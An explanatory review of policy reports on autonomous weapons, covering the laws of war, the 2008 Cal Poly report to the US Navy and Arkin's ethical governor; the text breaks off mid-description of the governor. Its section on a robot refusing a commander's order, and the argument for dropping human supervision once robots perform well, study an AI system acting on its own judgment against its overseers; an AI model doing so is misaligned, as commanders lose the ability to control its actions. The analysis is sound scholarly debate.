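# Built-in safeguards, restraint and human oversight for autonomous military robots: what the policy reports argue

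## Military robots, the laws of war and the reports about them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for more than forty years, most of them guns and missiles that defend ships and bases. Since about 2007, governments, universities, humanitarian organisations and campaigners have published many reports on what should happen as armed robots move towards places where civilians live. They largely agree on the danger, which is that a machine will attack someone it should have left alone. They disagree about whether the safeguard belongs in the machine's software, in the orders and training of the people who use it, or in a law that keeps a person in control of each use of force.

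### What makes a weapon autonomous

The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980, on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the gun, it detects incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The crew is left out of that sequence because a missile that has slipped past a ship's other defences may be seconds from impact. Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for a Navy weapons laboratory, that engineers designed such guns to respond faster than people can. The Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at a missile from a magazine of 1,550, so a full load lasts about twenty seconds. Sailors decide when to put the gun in its automatic mode, but after that nobody picks the target or approves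 the burst.

A Reaper drone looks far more like a robot but is much less autonomous in the sense that matters here. It is called unmanned because nobody is aboard, but the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, a 2007 planning document, lists a crew of one pilot and one sensor operator. They sit in a ground station, sometimes on another continent, where they watch the video, choose the target and release the weapon. Software may do some of the flying. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report written at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) for the US Navy, counted the Reaper's predecessor, the Predator, as a robot to the extent that it handled tasks such as navigation for itself. But a drone that can fly itself to a village does not decide what to attack there.

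Lin and colleagues defined autonomy broadly, as a machine's capacity to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. That definition would include a robot lawnmower. The narrower definition at the head of this section covers only two functions, selecting a target and attacking it, but some weapons are still hard to classify. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's page on the Phalanx, describes a later model with control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. The same gun can therefore be autonomous or not, depending on how the crew sets it up.

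In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these matters at the Pentagon, treat autonomy as a spectrum. They complain that people who use the same phrase may be picturing anything from a cruise missile that can work without GPS to a machine that chooses whom to kill and when. They also distinguish weapons from the software that some headquarters now use to recommend targets. The software is not a weapon, because people review its suggestions and pass the targets they accept to whoever will carry out the strike, with weapons that may or may not be autonomous.

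Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the human role in an attack in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding, firing and checking the result. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A Reaper drone, for example, launches a missile only when its crew fires it. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an air-defence battery may open fire on incoming rockets, and its operator can halt it if a friendly helicopter strays into the area. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or watches in order to stop it. An example is a munition that circles beyond radio range, detects the emissions of an enemy radar and dives on it.

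These terms still shape policy. In June 2026 Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that revised American targeting doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop" and describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, which would be a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

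### The legal duties

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. They apply regardless of the weapon used. Much of their modern wording on attacks comes from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its central duties as binding custom.

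Distinction, which the 2008 reports call discrimination, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A patrol may shoot back at a gunman on a roof but may not aim at the family sheltering on the floor below. The laws of war also forbid attacks on fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so wearing a uniform does not always make someone a lawful target.

Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. For example, a commander may not bring down an occupied apartment block to kill one lookout. An attack is judged by what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand, and no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given military advantage.

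The duty to take precautions in attack applies from the planning stage until the weapon lands. Those who plan an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians where possible, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, a drone crew following an ammunition lorry through a crowded market should wait until it reaches open road if they lose nothing by waiting.

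Rules of engagement are separate from the laws of war. They are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force, often set for one mission. They cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter. For example, soldiers at a checkpoint may have orders to shout, then fire a flare, then fire a warning shot before shooting at a car that has failed to stop, even where the law alone would let them shoot sooner.

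The Phalanx faces few of these difficulties. On the open sea, an object diving at a warship at the speed of a missile is almost always a missile, and civilians are seldom near where it comes down. A robot in a street would have to distinguish fighters without uniforms from people who carry rifles to guard their shops, and judge whether wounded men are still fighting. Forty years of automatic ship defence therefore provide little evidence about armed robots on land.

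### Why the reports began around 2007

By the mid-2000s, robots were ordinary equipment in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lin and colleagues at Cal Poly cited news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 of them there. The Department of Defense counted over 11,000 improvised-bomb incidents that ground robots had responded to by October 2006, and almost 400,000 flight hours by unmanned aircraft, excluding small hand-launched ones. Most of the ground robots dealt with bombs and were unarmed. A few were armed, such as SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle that could mount a machine gun, but in 2008 a soldier still fired the weapon from a safe distance. According to Lin and colleagues, South Korea already had an armed sentry robot that could fire on its own.

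The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5408*, the defence authorisation for fiscal year 2001, called for a third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues called these targets mandates and feared that the deadlines would encourage a rush to market, but the statute describes only "a goal" of fielding "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". Under its definitions, remotely controlled vehicles count the same as autonomous ones, so it did not require weapons that pick their own targets. The deep-strike fleet was also small, made up of two types of stealth aircraft and at least 30 unmanned machines still to come.

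There was still pressure to adopt unmanned systems. *Senators Love Robots* (2006), a post on Military.com, reproduced a Senate committee's draft under which the Pentagon would prefer unmanned systems in new programmes, and anyone who wanted a crewed vehicle would first need a certificate that an unmanned one could not do the job. The Army missed the ground-vehicle target. Heidi Shyu, then the service's head of acquisition, blamed cost and technical difficulty, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*.

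The 2007 roadmap set out about $24 billion of planned spending on unmanned systems over seven years, nearly nine-tenths of it for aircraft. Lin and colleagues were surprised that so comprehensive a document never used the word "ethics" and, as they read it, acknowledged no risk beyond a passing mention of privacy. The criticism about risk is too harsh. In a sentence that Lin and colleagues quote, the Department of Defense called the arming of unmanned systems "highly controversial" and recommended a "crawl-walk-run" approach. Its planners also worried that jammed weapons might go off near recovery crews and that enemies might capture a vehicle through an insecure radio link, and they cited the standing rule that a lawyer must review every new weapon. On when an armed robot should hold fire, however, they said only that they expected rules of engagement to follow the precedent of earlier weapons.

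The planners took two positions on the human role. In one passage, they had people authorising the use of weapons even in highly autonomous systems. In another, they described the "ultimate goal" as replacing operators with a mechanical equivalent of equal or better speed and memory, and in a third they wrote that more autonomous operations with weapons "may be considered" as confidence grows. In 2007 they thought machines were at least a decade from recognising targets in natural conditions. The Pentagon now plans a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

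Accidents added to the unease about military robots. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's soldiers and wounding 14 others. In April 2008, the press reported that armed SWORDS robots in Iraq had turned their guns on friendly troops without a command. According to later reports, this did not happen, and the only malfunctions were in earlier testing. Lin and colleagues, writing in December 2008, thought the full story had not yet come out.

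### Who pays for a report, and who is meant to read it

The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's own work is the clearest case of military-funded research. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, supported it with two awards, and the university released it to the public in February 2009. In the press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), the group commended the sponsor for its foresight. The group addressed policymakers, soldiers, scientists and the public, and stated that its purpose was "not to encumber research" on military robots but to guide it responsibly and head off a public backlash. A sponsor of such research could accept that purpose, but the group still criticised the Pentagon's roadmap and asked whether just-war theory allows autonomous fighting machines at all. In work of this kind, the money probably influences the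 choice of question (how to build the thing well) more than any single finding.

Reports written by or for a defence ministry are closer to its decisions than independent reports are. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence issued a doctrine note, a paper that sets out working ideas for its own forces, on unmanned aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on autonomy in 2012. The ministry sets the question for such reports, and its officers and officials are the first readers. The writers know the weapons and procedures better than independent writers do, but they also have every reason to conclude that existing procedures need only some repair. Their reports are still the best evidence of what a ministry believed at the time.

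Parliamentary inquiries are also publicly funded, but the committees that run them answer to the legislature. A House of Lords committee took evidence on AI in weapons in 2023 and addressed its recommendations to the British government, which normally replies in writing. Members can press ministers in public. However, inquiries depend on who agrees to testify and what the ministry will declassify, and a report that several parties must sign tends to recommend what they can all accept.

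The United Nations expert, Christof Heyns, is a South African human rights lawyer who reported to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as its special rapporteur on unlawful killings. The UN pays its rapporteurs no salary, so any bias would come from his mandate. Someone whose job is to examine unlawful killings by states will consider the right to life before military advantage.

Humanitarian and campaign organisations both write mainly for governments that might negotiate a treaty, but their funding is quite different. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, gets most of its money from governments, including some that build these weapons. It also needs the trust of armies to reach prisoners and the wounded. Both constraints favour careful legal drafting. Human Rights Watch, which began publishing on the subject in 2012, relies on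 private donors and takes no government money. It can make accusations more freely, but a campaign needs a danger the public can grasp and a demand it can repeat, which leaves little room to discuss weapons that cause few problems.

### Three positions

In all these documents, a safeguard is a feature of the machine, its deployment or its supervision meant to prevent unlawful or unintended harm. Restraint is narrower. It means that the weapon holds fire, or its commanders keep it from use, where an attack would be unlawful, doubtful or unnecessary. Some researchers, including the Cal Poly team and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, would build restraint into the machine, with software that checks a proposed attack against coded rules. Defence ministries have mostly preferred to secure restraint through testing, senior review and training commanders to judge when a weapon is fit for the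 task. The United States has had a written policy along these lines since 2012. Campaigners, the Red Cross and many of the states in the treaty talks want the law to require human control and to prohibit weapons that people cannot control well enough. In practice these positions overlap, and supporters of a treaty may also want software safeguards.

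## The 2008 Cal Poly report to the US Navy: program restraint and deploy slowly

In their 2008 report, Lin and colleagues wrote mainly about machines that nobody had yet built. They recommended that engineers program armed robots to hold fire where an attack would be unlawful, and that commanders keep the robots away from civilians until long testing had shown that the programming worked.

### Better than soldiers

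Following Arkin, Lin and colleagues asked for a robot that behaves better than soldiers do, not a perfectly ethical one. Above all, they wanted it to break the laws of war and the rules of engagement less often. They thought this was a low standard, citing surveys of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. In 2006, about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated a non-combatant unnecessarily. Well over a third approved of torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. A survey published in 2008 had similar results.

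A robot would not feel fear or anger, or seek revenge for dead friends. It could also record what the soldiers around it did, which Lin and colleagues expected to deter some abuses. But they also thought that soldiers who know a robot is recording them may trust one another less and withhold help even when it is justified.

The surveys measure attitudes and deliberate cruelty, though. A robot is more likely to fail by mistaking a spade for a rifle, and the surveys do not show how often soldiers do that. A robot might therefore commit no atrocities and still kill more civilians than a platoon would. Lin and colleagues partly dealt with this by requiring that robots pose no greater risk of collateral damage than human soldiers do. But they gave no figure for the soldiers, so a tester would have nothing to compare a robot's results with. They were also inconsistent about the standard, since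 they first wanted a robot that does better than soldiers but for deployment accepted one whose mistakes are, on average, no worse.

### Rules, learning and a soldier's virtues

The designers of a simple robot can list the situations it will meet and program a moral response to each in advance, which Lin and colleagues called operational morality. This stops working when the robot has more freedom of action, when its surroundings are too complicated to foresee, or when someone uses it for a job it was not designed for. The robot then needs what they called functional morality, the capacity to assess a situation for itself and respond to what matters morally in it. Lin and colleagues considered two ways of building that capacity.

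In a top-down design, programmers write general rules and the robot applies them. The familiar example is Isaac Asimov's three laws, which require his fictional robots not to harm a human being or let one come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect themselves. Earlier laws override later ones. Many of Asimov's plots center on cases where the laws deadlock or lead to absurd results. Lin and colleagues pointed out that an armed robot could not follow the first law, since its job may include killing people.

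Other rules would have the same kinds of problems. Two of them may conflict, or the robot may fail to recognize which one applies. Lin and colleagues gave the example of a surgeon holding a knife over a fallen soldier. A robot would have to know a good deal about medicine and human intentions to see that this is not an attack, and a rule about protecting the wounded doesn't contain that knowledge. Replacing all the rules with a single instruction to bring about the best outcome doesn't help either, because the robot would have to predict and compare the consequences of every possible action and might not finish in time to act. A robot that only follows rules can therefore do something terrible by following them in a situation its programmers never imagined.

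In a bottom-up design, the robot learns by trial and error, with rewards for good conduct, somewhat as a child does, so designers don't have to foresee every case. But such learning works best with one clear goal, such as winning at chess, and a soldier has several at once. In a new situation, a robot that has only learned this way can draw only on its own experience, and it will probably do badly if that experience does not fit. A trained neural network also gives no reasons for its choices, which is a problem for an officer who has to explain a death. Lin and colleagues judged the learning methods of 2008 too crude to teach a robot morality. Machine learning has advanced enormously since then, but their worry about unfamiliar situations did not depend on the weakness of those methods.

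They therefore preferred a hybrid, in which the robot has some fixed rules and learns how to act well within them. Their model was virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, which judges a person's character more than individual acts and holds that people develop good character through practice. Virtues depend on the role, so good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman. A military robot would need a soldier's virtues. It should be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable in telling them apart, even in situations its programmers had not foreseen. It could learn better ways to achieve its goals, but it could not change the part of its program that held the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

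This is thin engineering advice. Lin and colleagues did not say how to train a virtue or how a tester would recognise one, and in their conclusions they called for more work on what a "warrior code of ethics" would contain. Combining the two methods also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because a fixed rule against shooting civilians does not protect a civilian whom the learned part of the system has misclassified as a fighter.

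### The laws of war as a stand-in

Since nobody could build the hybrid in 2008, Lin and colleagues settled for a robot that engineers would program to obey the laws of war. The military would add the rules of engagement for each mission. States have already agreed on these laws in writing, so the Navy would not have to choose between moral theories. The robot would have only a "virtuous partial character", and commanders would send it only into situations that this character could handle.

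The laws are less precise than this plan needs. Lin and colleagues asked whether a force may kill one high-ranking combatant if the attack will also kill five civilians or do $10 million of unnecessary damage. A programmer may need an exact number, which the proportionality rule does not supply. The substitute is itself a set of general rules, and applying it takes the same judgment that rules alone could not provide. Lin and colleagues admitted that the substitute was "much easier said than done" and that the problem of distinction would remain.

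### Four interim safeguards

If a robot cannot reliably tell a fighter from a bystander, a military can try to use it where it won't need to make that distinction. Lin and colleagues collected several such "workarounds."

The simplest is to operate armed robots only inside a kill box, a bounded area of heavy fighting where firing rules are looser and everyone present is presumed to be a lawful target. Civilians have presumably fled, and friendly troops either stay out or wear a sensor the robot can detect. Lin and colleagues thought kill boxes could also serve as a training ground for the first armed robots. They extended the idea to guarding a perimeter, as long as everyone knows the robot will treat trespassers as enemies and barriers keep out anyone who might wander in by accident, such as a child. They compared the remaining risk to that of a guard dog. The South Korean sentry gun already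 treated anyone who entered the zone between the two Koreas as an enemy.

The presumption that everyone in a kill box is a legitimate target is weak. People who are old, ill or trapped do not always flee, and civilians who stay behind keep their legal protection. North Koreans have crossed the border zone to defect. Even with no civilians present, a robot would have to recognise fighters who are wounded or surrendering, as Lin and colleagues noted, and these are most common where fighting is heavy. A robot that may treat everyone it meets as a target also gets little practice at distinguishing fighters from civilians, so a good record in a kill box would not show that it is safe in a street.

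John Canning, a Navy weapons engineer, proposed that robots should attack weapons and other machines instead of the people who use them. His talk *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* treated armed robots as a question of what the law of armed conflict allows. He gave it in September 2006, according to the agenda in *3rd Annual Disruptive Technology Conference* (2006), from NDIA, an American defence-industry association. In the 2008 version of the proposal that Lin and colleagues discussed, a robot facing a man with a rifle would aim to disable the rifle. If the man refused to put it down, he would be much more likely to be hurt, but the robot would not be targeting him. Lin and colleagues also listed an earlier paper by Canning among those that doubted whether a robot could tell combatants from non-combatants at all.

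Lin and colleagues cited an objection to Canning's proposal from the British roboticist Noel Sharkey. He argued that a robot may be unable to hit a weapon without hitting the person holding it, and may be unable to tell a weapon from another object. He gave the example of a child pointing an ice cream cone at a patrol robot. Lin and colleagues conceded that if Sharkey was right, Canning had only postponed the problem of distinction. They still thought the idea added a layer of protection and deserved more study.

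Better sensors might meet Sharkey's objection, but they would not remove a second, legal one. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36, points out that detecting a firearm is not enough to make the person handling it a valid target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures and location. A shopkeeper with a rifle behind the counter is a civilian. Calling the harm to the holder unintended also makes little difference, because anyone who fires a machine gun at a rifle in a man's hands expects to hit the man, and needs a legal justification for that as well. Canning's rule works much better against targets with nobody in or near them, such as an enemy's unmanned vehicle.

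Another safeguard is to give the robot no instinct for self-defence. A soldier who sees someone running towards a checkpoint may shoot because waiting could be fatal. Arkin suggested that a robot with no drive to preserve itself could wait, and so fire more conservatively. The philosopher Michael Walzer had argued that soldiers must accept some extra risk to themselves to reduce the risk to civilians, and a robot would do this without the difficulty people have.

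Lin and colleagues doubted that armies would accept so much restraint. The robots they had in mind cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and they asked whether such a robot should simply let a civilian destroy it. The risk of capture is a stronger objection than the cost, since few people would defend killing someone to save equipment. An enemy might trap a passive ground robot, recover it intact and reprogram it to attack its former owners, whereas a tank or an aircraft usually suffers heavy damage before anyone can take it. Lin and colleagues concluded that designers might have to compromise between restraint and protecting the machine, but did not say how to balance the two.

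The last measure is to give robots only non-lethal or less-than-lethal weapons at first, until they prove reliable. The report gives this half a sentence in its conclusions and records no objection to it. The measure has a clear advantage over the kill box, because a robot with such a weapon could work among people, where it is difficult to tell combatants from civilians, and its mistakes would usually injure people rather than kill them. But less-than-lethal weapons do sometimes kill, and they are of little use against an enemy with rifles. An army could learn a good deal from using such robots at a checkpoint, but much less about how they would behave in a battle.

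### Who bears the risk

To decide when a robot is safe enough to use, Lin and colleagues took five factors from a business ethics textbook: consent, informed consent, the affected population, seriousness and probability.

Consent means that the people at risk have voluntarily accepted that risk. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that it would be wrong to use an autonomous robot because nobody could fairly be held responsible for what it does. Lin and colleagues replied that the robot is a tool because it has no goals of its own, so the commander who deploys it accepts the risk and is responsible for the result, except where a programmer or manufacturer is at fault. They recognised that this does not establish consent for civilians, who have not accepted the risk.

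Informed consent means that people also know what they are accepting. Lin and colleagues found no obligation to obtain it from anyone, and concluded that the morality of using robots does not depend on it. In their view, enemy soldiers have no right to know what weapons they face, and a force's own soldiers have no general right to safety from its weapons. They held that the laws of war give civilians no right to know their level of risk, and that explaining it to an enemy's population might even count as terrorism.

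That argument is hasty, because an attacker already has a legal duty to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. Telling a town that armed robots are on patrol, and how to behave near one, would be a similar kind of warning. The proposal for robot sentries also depends on such a warning, since it is acceptable only if everyone knows what will happen to trespassers.

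The other three factors are the affected population, seriousness and probability. The affected population matters because civilians, unlike troops, have not taken on a dangerous role. Seriousness is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely it is. For each factor, Lin and colleagues held that it would be wrong to use robots that put civilians at greater risk than ordinary soldiers do.

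Lin and colleagues then asked who should judge whether a risk is acceptable. They rejected leaving it to individual soldiers and doubted that the opinion of a reasonable member of the community would be a reliable guide. The remaining option was objective evidence, but the first good evidence of a new robot's errors may come from the deaths it causes. They called this the first-generation problem and proposed testing in stages. The robot would start in artificial settings with no people in them, pass a series of harder and more realistic tests, and meet civilians only at the end. They borrowed the Pentagon's phrase "crawl-walk-run" for this gradual rollout and called it a moral minimum. They also admitted that no amount of testing would find every fault in a program with millions of lines of code.

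Lin and colleagues saw human supervision as a safeguard mostly for the early stages. They expected that keeping a person in the loop would soon make robots seriously less effective in battle, and they noted that a kill switch helps only after something has gone wrong. Once a robot could distinguish targets as well as its remote operator, they thought, the principles of just war would permit using it without an operator and might even require doing so. On this point they differ most from people who want the law to require human control.

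The five factors are useful questions, but Lin and colleagues did not say which official must answer them or what should happen if the answers are bad. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, later drew up a list of questions closer to ordinary military practice (CNA, 2021). It took the questions from documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomy in weapons. Procurement staff can use the list to write requirements for a new system, and commanders can use it as a checklist before deploying the system.

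### The robot that refuses an order

Lin and colleagues described a case in which a commander orders a robot to attack a house known to shelter insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside. Because it is programmed to minimise civilian casualties, it refuses. Lin and colleagues left open whether the robot should prevail, because it may know more about the situation, or the officer, whose order is legitimate as far as the officer knows. They also asked who would be responsible for what followed. They worried that if robots may refuse orders, soldiers may claim more room to refuse as well, although an army depends on obedience to lawful orders.

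Elsewhere in the report, Lin and colleagues were less hesitant. They saw a substantial argument for robots in the claim that a properly programmed one would refuse an unlawful order, "unlike human soldiers who are trained to unfailingly follow all orders". That description is wrong at least for American soldiers, who must obey lawful orders but can be punished for carrying out plainly unlawful ones. In their reply to Sparrow, Lin and colleagues also wrote that a properly programmed robot could not intentionally disobey. This is compatible with refusing an unlawful order only if the program ranks the laws of war above the commander's orders, so that the robot is following a higher-ranked instruction when it refuses.

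The duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful resolves more of this case than the report suggested. The order may have been lawful when the officer gave it, but the discovery of the children changes what the officer can reasonably expect. The robot is therefore most useful if it stops and reports what it has detected. An officer who then repeats the order knows about the children and is plainly responsible for the result.

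The decision gets harder when the robot may be wrong. Lin and colleagues expected it to estimate the number of people inside the house from sound, heat, movement and aerial reconnaissance. A mistaken refusal to attack does little harm if the house is merely a hiding place, since the force can watch it and attack another day. But if gunmen in the house are firing on a trapped patrol, a mistaken refusal may get the patrol killed. The robot also needs the right test. In an earlier version of the case, Lin and colleagues had it hold its missile because civilians greatly outnumbered insurgents, but proportionality also takes the military advantage into account.

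Designers must also decide whether the officer can overrule the robot's refusal. If so, the refusal is only a warning, which a determined or careless officer can ignore. Without an override, a faulty sensor can block a lawful attack that soldiers' lives depend on. Designers face the same choice with Arkin's ethical governor, software that can suppress an attack.

### Would robots make war more likely?

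Several critics objected that military robots would make political leaders more willing to go to war. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argued that robots would reduce the number of soldiers killed and so make fighting less politically damaging. Sparrow and Sharkey made similar arguments. Lin and colleagues agreed that there is "something sensible" in the idea that terrible consequences discourage war, but they rejected the objection.

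One reply in the report is that robots do not change what makes a war just. A just war must still, among other things, be a last resort and have a just cause such as self-defence. This is true but does not answer Asaro, who was predicting how leaders would behave. Leaders can start more unjust wars even if the definition of an unjust war stays the same.

The report also argues that this objection would rule out too much. If it is wrong to make war less harmful to one's own side, then it is wrong to improve armour or battlefield medicine, and armies should perhaps go back to bayonets. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the effect on politicians is enough by itself to rule out robots, but it does not show that the effect is absent or unimportant. A government can value the lives that robots save and still count a greater readiness to fight as a drawback. Robots may also have a larger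 effect than armour does, because they can take a country's soldiers out of danger altogether.

The remaining reply was deterrence, the idea that a strong enough force might discourage anyone from starting a war with its owner. Lin and colleagues thought any lowering of the barriers to war might be temporary, but they admitted that this could lead to an arms race. In another chapter, they predicted that other countries would copy the technology, which would remove the advantage that deterrence depends on. Deterrence also influences the opponent's decisions, while Asaro was worried about those of the leaders who own the robots.

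Some evidence supports one step in Asaro's argument, that the safety of a country's own troops affects public support. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) reported a survey, published by Michael Horowitz in 2016, in which Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect US forces. But people who would use a robot to protect soldiers already in danger might still oppose sending anyone, human or robot, into a new war. Asaro's prediction is plausible but unproven. It gives legislatures a reason to watch decisions to use force more closely, but it is not a sufficient reason to ban the machines.

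### No pause in research

Lin and colleagues also rejected a moratorium. They considered the precautionary principle, under which researchers would slow down or stop until the possible catastrophes were addressed. They thought many of the dangers were not imminent enough to justify this, and that ethicists could study the problems while engineers kept working. They noted that a pause would go against the outlook of both engineers and military planners. In their discussion of proliferation, they added that a country that stopped alone would only handicap itself. They accepted that a pause might deserve serious consideration in what they took to be the distant future.

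The report's example of someone who wants a pause is a person afraid of "Terminator" scenarios, in which machines turn on humanity. That fear is easier to dismiss than the more immediate dangers that take up most of the report. It describes the South Korean sentry gun and the South African cannon accident, and it calls the problem of distinction one of the most urgent. It also warns that lethal robots might develop faster than engineers could make them safe, which is what would go wrong if ethics and engineering proceeded side by side and ethics fell behind.

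Lin and colleagues were stricter about deployment than about research. They wrote that if robots fail their tests, it may be immoral to deploy them. In practice, that is a moratorium on use among civilians until the robots pass. The argument that a country should not stop alone is reasonable, but it does not count against an agreement under which rivals stop together. Lin and colleagues thought that proliferation would probably require new treaties.

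Lin and colleagues warned that a military might point to ethicists and scientists like themselves as a reason to go ahead with autonomous robots, with no real plan to act on their findings. They credited the concern to Sharkey and thought such abuse would be fairly easy to spot. One could measure a defence organisation's commitment by how much it spends on robot ethics, and it would be obvious if the organisation ignored its experts. They added that by then it might be too late for the people harmed.

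Neither check is reliable. A ministry that only wanted to appear responsible would also pay for ethics research, so the spending doesn't show that it is sincere. Outsiders can tell that a ministry has ignored advice only if they can see what it builds, and Lin and colleagues wrote that much of the work on military robots was probably secret. They asked for a balance between security and public disclosure, but did not propose giving anyone outside the military the right to inspect the test results.

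## Arkin's ethical governor: software that can veto an attack

Since 2006 the Army Research Office, which funds basic science for the US Army, had been paying Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology to try to build the kind of restraint that the Cal Poly team asked for. The final report on the contract, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), described two tasks, which were to find out what people thought of robots that kill and to build an "artificial conscience" for one. The project supported only a tenth of Arkin's time, half the time of three graduate students and part of an undergraduate's, but it produced the most detailed proposal of its period for building restraint into the machine.

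### Why Arkin expected robots to do better than soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin was convinced that robots could behave better in battle than soldiers do, though he did not expect any robot to behave perfectly. He gave six reasons. Three also appear in the Cal Poly report: robots need not shoot first in self-defence, they feel no fear or anger, and they can report soldiers' misconduct. He also expected robots to have better sensors, such as radar that works through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thought this had contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

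Most of this was a forecast about machines that did not exist, but Arkin had data for the human side of the comparison. The data came from a survey that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the Army's announcement of the results, gave the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. The survey was the first in the series to include questions about ethics, which commanders in Iraq had asked for so that they could improve training.

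Arkin quoted twelve of the findings, including the admissions of mistreatment and the support for torture that Lin and colleagues also cited. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Seventeen percent thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to get the mission done. More than a quarter had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know what to do, despite their training. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

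The sample was not typical of the whole force. Officials said they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, according to an Associated Press report, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007). Published versions of the results also differ. The findings Arkin quoted imply that 55% of soldiers would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent non-combatant, but *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44%. The difference may be due to how unanswered questions were treated.

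A larger problem with using this survey to argue for a robot that shoots more carefully is that Arkin's software would control only lethal force. In the table that Warner and colleagues reprinted, the abuses that soldiers admitted to committing themselves were insults, unnecessary damage to property, and hitting or kicking people.

Arkin concluded that it was unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". Warner and colleagues tested one kind of training, which a division in Iraq began in late 2007. Officers and sergeants led their own soldiers in discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about ethical choices in clips from war films such as *Platoon*. The researchers compared 397 soldiers in one brigade before the training with 421 in the same brigade about three months after it. The share who said they had damaged property unnecessarily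 fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may just have learned which answers their officers wanted. But if such training can produce even half of this improvement, Arkin's robots would have to outperform soldiers who behave better than those in his survey.

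He also cited a study of 400 American infantrymen in the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since disputed the numbers. Arkin presented them as a sign of how hard it is to make people fight. But reluctance to kill is also a kind of restraint, and a robot would have only as much of it as its programmers built in.

### What the governor checks

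Arkin named the ethical governor after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine's speed within safe limits. It sits between a robot's weapons and its controller, which decides what the robot does next, including whether to fire. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner described it as largely a "bolt-on component" that engineers could add to a robot whose other software they had designed separately. When the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor tests it against coded rules. If the action fails, the governor either stops the robot from firing or substitutes an acceptable alternative.

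The rules, which Arkin called constraints, come in two types. A prohibition forbids an attack, and an obligation requires one. Prohibitions mostly express the laws of war, though rules of engagement can add others, such as a ban on firing outside the mission area. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a plain-language explanation for the operator and a logical form for the machine. One prohibition in the prototype reads:

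TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The governor blocks the attack if both parts are true, meaning that the robot has identified an enemy target and the target is close to a protected place. This is stricter than the law, which protects a museum but not a tank parked beside it. The rule also does not account for whether the enemy is using the museum as a firing position, which can end the building's legal protection. Leaving out some of the judgment that the law requires gave Arkin's team a rule that a computer can apply.

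The governor stores the laws of war in long-term memory, which carries over from one mission to the next, and each mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory. Changing the coded laws requires "two-key" permission, so no one can rewrite them alone.

Before the governor can apply any rule, it needs to know what the target is. The robot's perception software must supply a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty score, λ (lambda), for that classification. Before the mission, commanders set a threshold, τ (tau), for each class. The governor then works in a fixed order, provided that someone has authorised lethal force, accepted responsibility for it and established a military need:

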